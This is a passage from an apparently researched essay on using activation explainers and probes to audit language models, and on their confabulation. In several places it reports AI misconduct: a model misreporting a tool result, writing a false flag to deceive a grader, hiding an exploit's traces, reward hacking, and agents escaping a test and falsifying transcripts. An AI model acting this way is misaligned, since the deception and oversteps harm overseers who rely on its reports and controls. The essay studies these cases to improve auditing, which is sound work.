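A second case has better evidence. Llama often wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers about such comparisons. Date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, so the concepts pointed to something that affects the model's behaviour.

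The narrow channel can also block information. Without it, the decoder was better at revealing a secret hint, and it recognised the danger more than three times as often on one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions. On a different jailbreak, which presents the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder did best with the channel, recognising the danger half the time. Longer training helped with several of these tasks, but the quality of the concepts levelled off at around 100 million tokens.

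Huang and colleagues did not measure how often their decoder confabulates. The channel limits what reaches the decoder, but the decoder is a language model and can add details from its general knowledge. For example, it can still turn a concept for legal contexts into a story about lawsuits. The reader does get a short list of evidence to compare with the story.

### Training the target model to be readable

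If an activation doesn't contain a fact in a usable form, no explainer can report it reliably. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto therefore changes the target model, using a method called RECAP. Simple linear predictors read the model's activations during training and try to identify chosen content, such as whether a certain word occurred recently. Their error becomes part of the model's own training loss:

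$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

The weight w sets how much other performance is sacrificed to keep this content readable. Dingeto then trains new probes to check the result, because the original predictors could have adapted to the model.

In the artificial stories about characters and objects, the method removed the private codes. New probes read all the chosen content in all five runs, and new NLAs stated it correctly almost every time. The model's language loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

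On Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text, the results were more mixed. Dingeto chose 64 words to keep readable. Probes then detected them with an AUC of 0.97–0.99, up from 0.77–0.80. Language loss rose by about 0.010 nats, which lowers the probability of the typical correct token by about 1%. This increase was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14–0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by roughly 13% to 18%.

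A new verbalizer's statements about which words had occurred were true 44% to 46% of the time, compared with about 6% for an ordinary Pythia. A probe on the same activations was right about 80% of the time when set to find the same share of the words. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth brought the verbalizer up to the probe's accuracy. Since the probe is a much simpler tool and could read the information, missing information alone can't explain the confabulation here.

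Dingeto proposes letting the verbalizer make claims and using the probe to check them. The check still worked when an adversary picked false words that would keep the reconstruction score high. The probe separated true from false claims with an AUC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, but did no better than chance on the ordinary model.

This protection covers only the chosen content. On words that Dingeto had not chosen, the probe did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. Developers have to build the method into training, and further training without the predictors weakens the effect within a few hundred steps. The chosen content may also be present in the activation without affecting behaviour. If a developer already knows what to look for and has a probe that finds it, the verbalizer adds little on that subject. RECAP is probably most useful for spot checks, where an explainer's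 accuracy on content that a probe can verify gives some idea of how much it confabulates.

### Why a judge may reward saying less

Any reward for accuracy can make silence or vagueness the best policy. Suppose that a specific claim earns g if it is true and loses c if it is false, and that a vague claim always earns a small amount v. An explainer that is right with probability p gains from being specific only if

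$$p\,g - (1-p)\,c > v, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c+v}{c+g}$$

If g and c are both 1 and v is 0.1, a specific claim scores higher on average than a vague one only when p exceeds 55%. In the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, the source text supported only about 28% of the claims about named entities. An NLA with that accuracy would score highest under this reward by naming nothing, which would remove its correct names along with the false ones. Bazzani and Mossing's rubric gave vague statements almost no credit, but a small credit is still better than a loss. Raising g would bring back both the correct names and the false ones.

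An explainer could avoid this trade-off by identifying its poorly supported claims and dropping only those. The results on confidence suggest that oracles have some of the information needed to do this, although they don't report it when asked. Training that used this information might reduce false claims with less loss of detail.

Rewards that don't target truth directly can fail in similar ways. In the AVPO experiments, rewarding only general meaning raised the score for meaning from 25 to 36 but lowered the match between names and numbers from 23 to 20. Adding a reward for names and numbers recovered most of that loss. Dingeto's first attempt to keep 512 words readable in Pythia failed because the predictors learned to call every word absent, which is nearly always correct for rare words but gives no information about the activation. Giving the rare cases more weight solved the problem.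 Dingeto also tried rewarding a verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The verbalizer increased its reward by merging and rearranging its sentences, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement.

A judge also shapes explanations by what it doesn't score. Bazzani and Mossing's judge doesn't reward or penalize statements about the model's inner state, because it can't check them. Their reward can therefore teach an NLA to stop inventing details such as universities and record labels, but it doesn't discourage the NLA from inventing motives for the model.

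## How far can an audit trust claims that nobody can check?

An auditor who finds that a model misreported a result wants to know whether it made a mistake or meant to mislead. An explainer may offer an answer, but the transcript can't confirm it. The false-claim rates for NLAs come from statements about the input text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their own rates don't cover claims about what the model thinks. Anthropic acknowledges that errors in claims about the model's thinking are also harder to catch, because there is no original text to compare them with.

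### Does accuracy about the text carry over to motives?

Errors in checkable claims are a reason to expect errors in uncheckable ones, mainly because the same model writes both from the same activation. A verbalizer that fills a gap with a likely surname will probably also fill one with a likely motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it is natural to worry about uncheckable claims once checkable ones have proved unreliable, and they apply the same rules of thumb to both.

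Even if accuracy carries over, it isn't obvious which figure to use. The source text supported about 64% of the thematic claims by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 24% of the specific details. "The model is thinking about a grader" resembles a theme, while "the model added this line to fool a check on the file format" is closer to a detail. Both figures also come from ordinary text, which made up about 95% of the NLA's training data. Audits mostly deal with chats and long agent transcripts. Vitenko's NLA for a small Qwen model reconstructed activations much worse on reasoning than on web pages and chats.

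Claims about motives could be more accurate than claims about details. An activation late in a passage is unlikely to preserve a surname from the beginning, but a plan that is shaping the next few words has to be represented somewhere.

Claims that nobody can check are also probably less accurate than those that can be checked. When Claude wrote the descriptions for the warm start, it could copy names and dates from the passage, but it had to guess what the target model was thinking. There are also few plausible motives, so a guess such as "It is hiding something" will sound right for almost any transcript in which a model has broken a rule, whether or not the activation supports it.

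Removing the claims that a check against the text shows to be false can make an explanation more misleading. Suppose an explanation makes five claims about the text and five about the model's thinking, and two of each are true. An auditor who deletes the false claims about the text is left with seven claims. The explanation now looks reliable because every claim that can be checked is true, but three of the seven are still false, all of them about the model's thinking.

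Bazzani and Mossing came closest to a direct test. An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with one option marked by a black square, and measured whether NLA explanations correctly reported a fact about the text, namely that the square marked the right answer. Bazzani and Mossing asked instead whether a misleading square had caused Qwen's mistake. Rewarding true claims about the text made such claims substantially more accurate, but the score on the question about causes barely changed. The test covered one small model, whose activations may not have contained the answer, but the result does not support using accuracy about the text to estimate accuracy about causes or motives.

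### Russian before the vodka

Anthropic's audits of its own models show what corroboration can add. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, which might have suggested Russia, but the NLA explanations mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and an activation can't reflect words that come later. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian.

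The explanations led the team to suspect that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated replies, and they later found such examples. This is good evidence because the suspicion was specific and the search could easily have found nothing. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they were the cause.

The discovery of faulty training examples supports the diagnosis better than it supports the wording of the explanations. Such examples could teach a model to guess the user's native language, or just to prepare a reply in Russian when certain cues appear. Either could lead the explanations to mention Russian often. The researchers counted references to each language, but these counts don't distinguish a belief about the user from preparation for the reply. That distinction matters to an auditor studying what Claude assumes about its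 users, though not to a developer who only needs to repair the data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe another odd behaviour, in which Claude kept answering 48 to a problem although its own calculations kept producing 24. The team already suspected that Claude had memorised problems with wrong answers before they consulted the NLA. Searching many loosely worded explanations for an idea and finding it is weaker evidence than if the idea had first come from the explanations.

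### The rigged calculation

The rigged code tool returned 492, but Claude answered 491. According to the NLA's explanations, Claude did this because it relied on a number it had worked out in advance. The system prompt included a statement that users couldn't see the tool's output, but also an instruction to report results accurately.

An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to a particular output, supported the NLA's account of where the answer came from. The graph also showed that Claude used the tool's result when it answered, though the earlier number had more influence.

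The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that Claude noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone. This is reasonable, since a plan would have had to exist earlier. But the inference relies on the NLA's explanations not mentioning deception at earlier tokens, and in the blackmail test the explanations omitted a suspicion that Claude had stated right next to the tokens being described.

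The word "deception" may not describe Claude's state. If the activation contained both 491 and 492, the verbalizer could have detected the mismatch and labelled it "deception" because mismatches between evidence and report are often called that. The attribution graph can't be used to tell whether this happened, because it traces where the number came from, not why Claude left out the conflict. An auditor can establish from the transcript alone that Claude failed to report the tool's result as instructed, but whether it meant to mislead remains open.

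### The No_macro_used flag

The most serious of these claims concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its capabilities. In one training task, the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. akulakov's blog post *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* reports that nothing else in the code referred to this variable. The NLA explanations described the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and mentioned a grader that probably checked for restrictions on the file format. The model had written none of this in its visible reasoning.

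The script shows both the macro and the false flag, so neither depends on the NLA. The NLA adds the purpose, for which the corroboration is weaker than in the other two cases. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), treats consistent mentions of a concept across positions as solid evidence.

That standard is risky here because the model has already processed the false flag when it produces each later token. A verbalizer that associates such flags with trickery could therefore repeat the same invented claim at each of those tokens.

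Other methods offer some support. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic's tools also found internal features related to concealment and strategic manipulation when the model took forbidden actions. This makes it more plausible that the model sometimes represents concealment, but such features would support the account of this particular script only if they were active at the flag. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up the case with the experiment on rewards for even numbers, but that experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 and a prompt that stated the reward openly.

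Part of the difficulty is that a trick is a natural reading of the flag, so anyone who saw only the script might suggest it. The flag could also be left over from an earlier plan to avoid macros, or be a habit that training had rewarded, with the model never considering a grader. It would be useful to run the NLA on scripts where the same flag is true. If the explanations still mentioned a trick, an auditor could learn very little from the phrase.

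A probe could provide a separate check. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored. A probe outputs only a score, so its output can't contain invented details. A high score at the flag would support the claim that the model was gaming its task, but not the NLA's account of what the grader was checking.

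People tend to drop the uncertainty when they retell the case. IST writes that the model reasoned internally about avoiding detection, and akulakov also presents the deception as established. Anthropic's announcement of NLAs uses "suggested" for Claude's beliefs about being tested, but "revealed" for its thoughts about avoiding detection.

An early version of Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLA explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit as deliberately made to look harmless. The first description adds little to what the model visibly did. The second is more useful because it points reviewers to particular lines of code they can examine.

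### A lead or a finding?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose using NLAs to generate hypotheses, then testing them with other methods that often take more resources. An explainer can be valuable for generating hypotheses even if it is usually wrong. Suppose one in ten of its claims about motives is correct, and each takes a day to investigate. An auditor who investigates them all will spend ten days per discovery, which may be well worth it before a major release. Reporting the claims without investigating them would make the auditor wrong nine times out of ten.

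The second method should not share the explainer's weaknesses. Two explainers built from the same target model and trained on descriptions that Claude wrote could easily report the same false motive. Training data and attribution graphs are better checks because they don't depend on the verbalizer. Probes and sparse autoencoders also have less capacity to confabulate, since they apply fairly simple operations to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that with an NLA, nobody can tell which part of the activation produced a given statement.

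Another option is to ask the target model afterwards, for example whether a transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with this. The question may prompt the model to combine clues it hadn't combined at the time, and its answer may be dishonest. They speculate that a verbalizer is less prone to the first problem because it receives only one activation. But they recognise that it could infer more than the activation encodes, and one activation late in a conversation may carry many clues.

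### What silence is worth

Audits often find no mention of a hidden motive, but this is weak evidence that none exists, partly because auditors can read only a small sample of activations. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens.

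If a motive is visible at k of the N tokens in a response, and an auditor samples n of them at random, the chance of missing it altogether is about

$$P(\text{miss}) = \left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^n$$

If 20 of a response's 5,000 tokens are relevant to the motive, a sample of 50 tokens would miss it 82% of the time, even if the NLA described every activation perfectly. An auditor who initially saw a 10% chance that the motive existed should still see a chance of about 8% after finding nothing.

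Bazzani and Mossing tried to improve coverage by averaging neighbouring activations and explaining the average. This made fabricated information easier to detect, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the fabricated passage. But it made the secret words in Taboo harder to find, because the surrounding tokens dilute them. Averaging therefore helps with states that last for many tokens but can hide a brief intention.

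A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only after a certain trigger. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when other interpretability methods can detect it, and an NLA might fail in the same way. They call the concern speculative and say it doesn't seem to have hindered their audits. But an audit would not normally reveal what its explanations had left out, so its apparent success is weak evidence against the concern. Auditing models with planted backdoors would be a better test.

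*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". An explainer's claims can demonstrate misalignment only if other evidence corroborates them, as it did to varying degrees in the cases above.

### From audits to monitoring

Anthropic has expanded its use of these methods. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments that used activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders as practical auditing tools. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

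Such readings can also become statistics. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments that were easy to exploit, compared with about 3% in real use. The difference is informative if the method makes similar errors in both settings. The 24% figure is harder to interpret alone because nobody knows how many of those episodes actually involved it.

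In May 2026, Anthropic still considered NLAs too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December the company was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that they were not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defence. Such a monitor can still be useful if it flags transcripts that other checks would miss, provided that somebody investigates before acting on its account of a motive.

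Lindsey considers this urgent because written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and claims about that are the hardest to verify.

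Anthropic's overall judgements still depend heavily on visible behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Outside investigators have had less opportunity to use explainers. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so written records need corroboration too. Activations might have helped corroborate them, but METR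 could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either.
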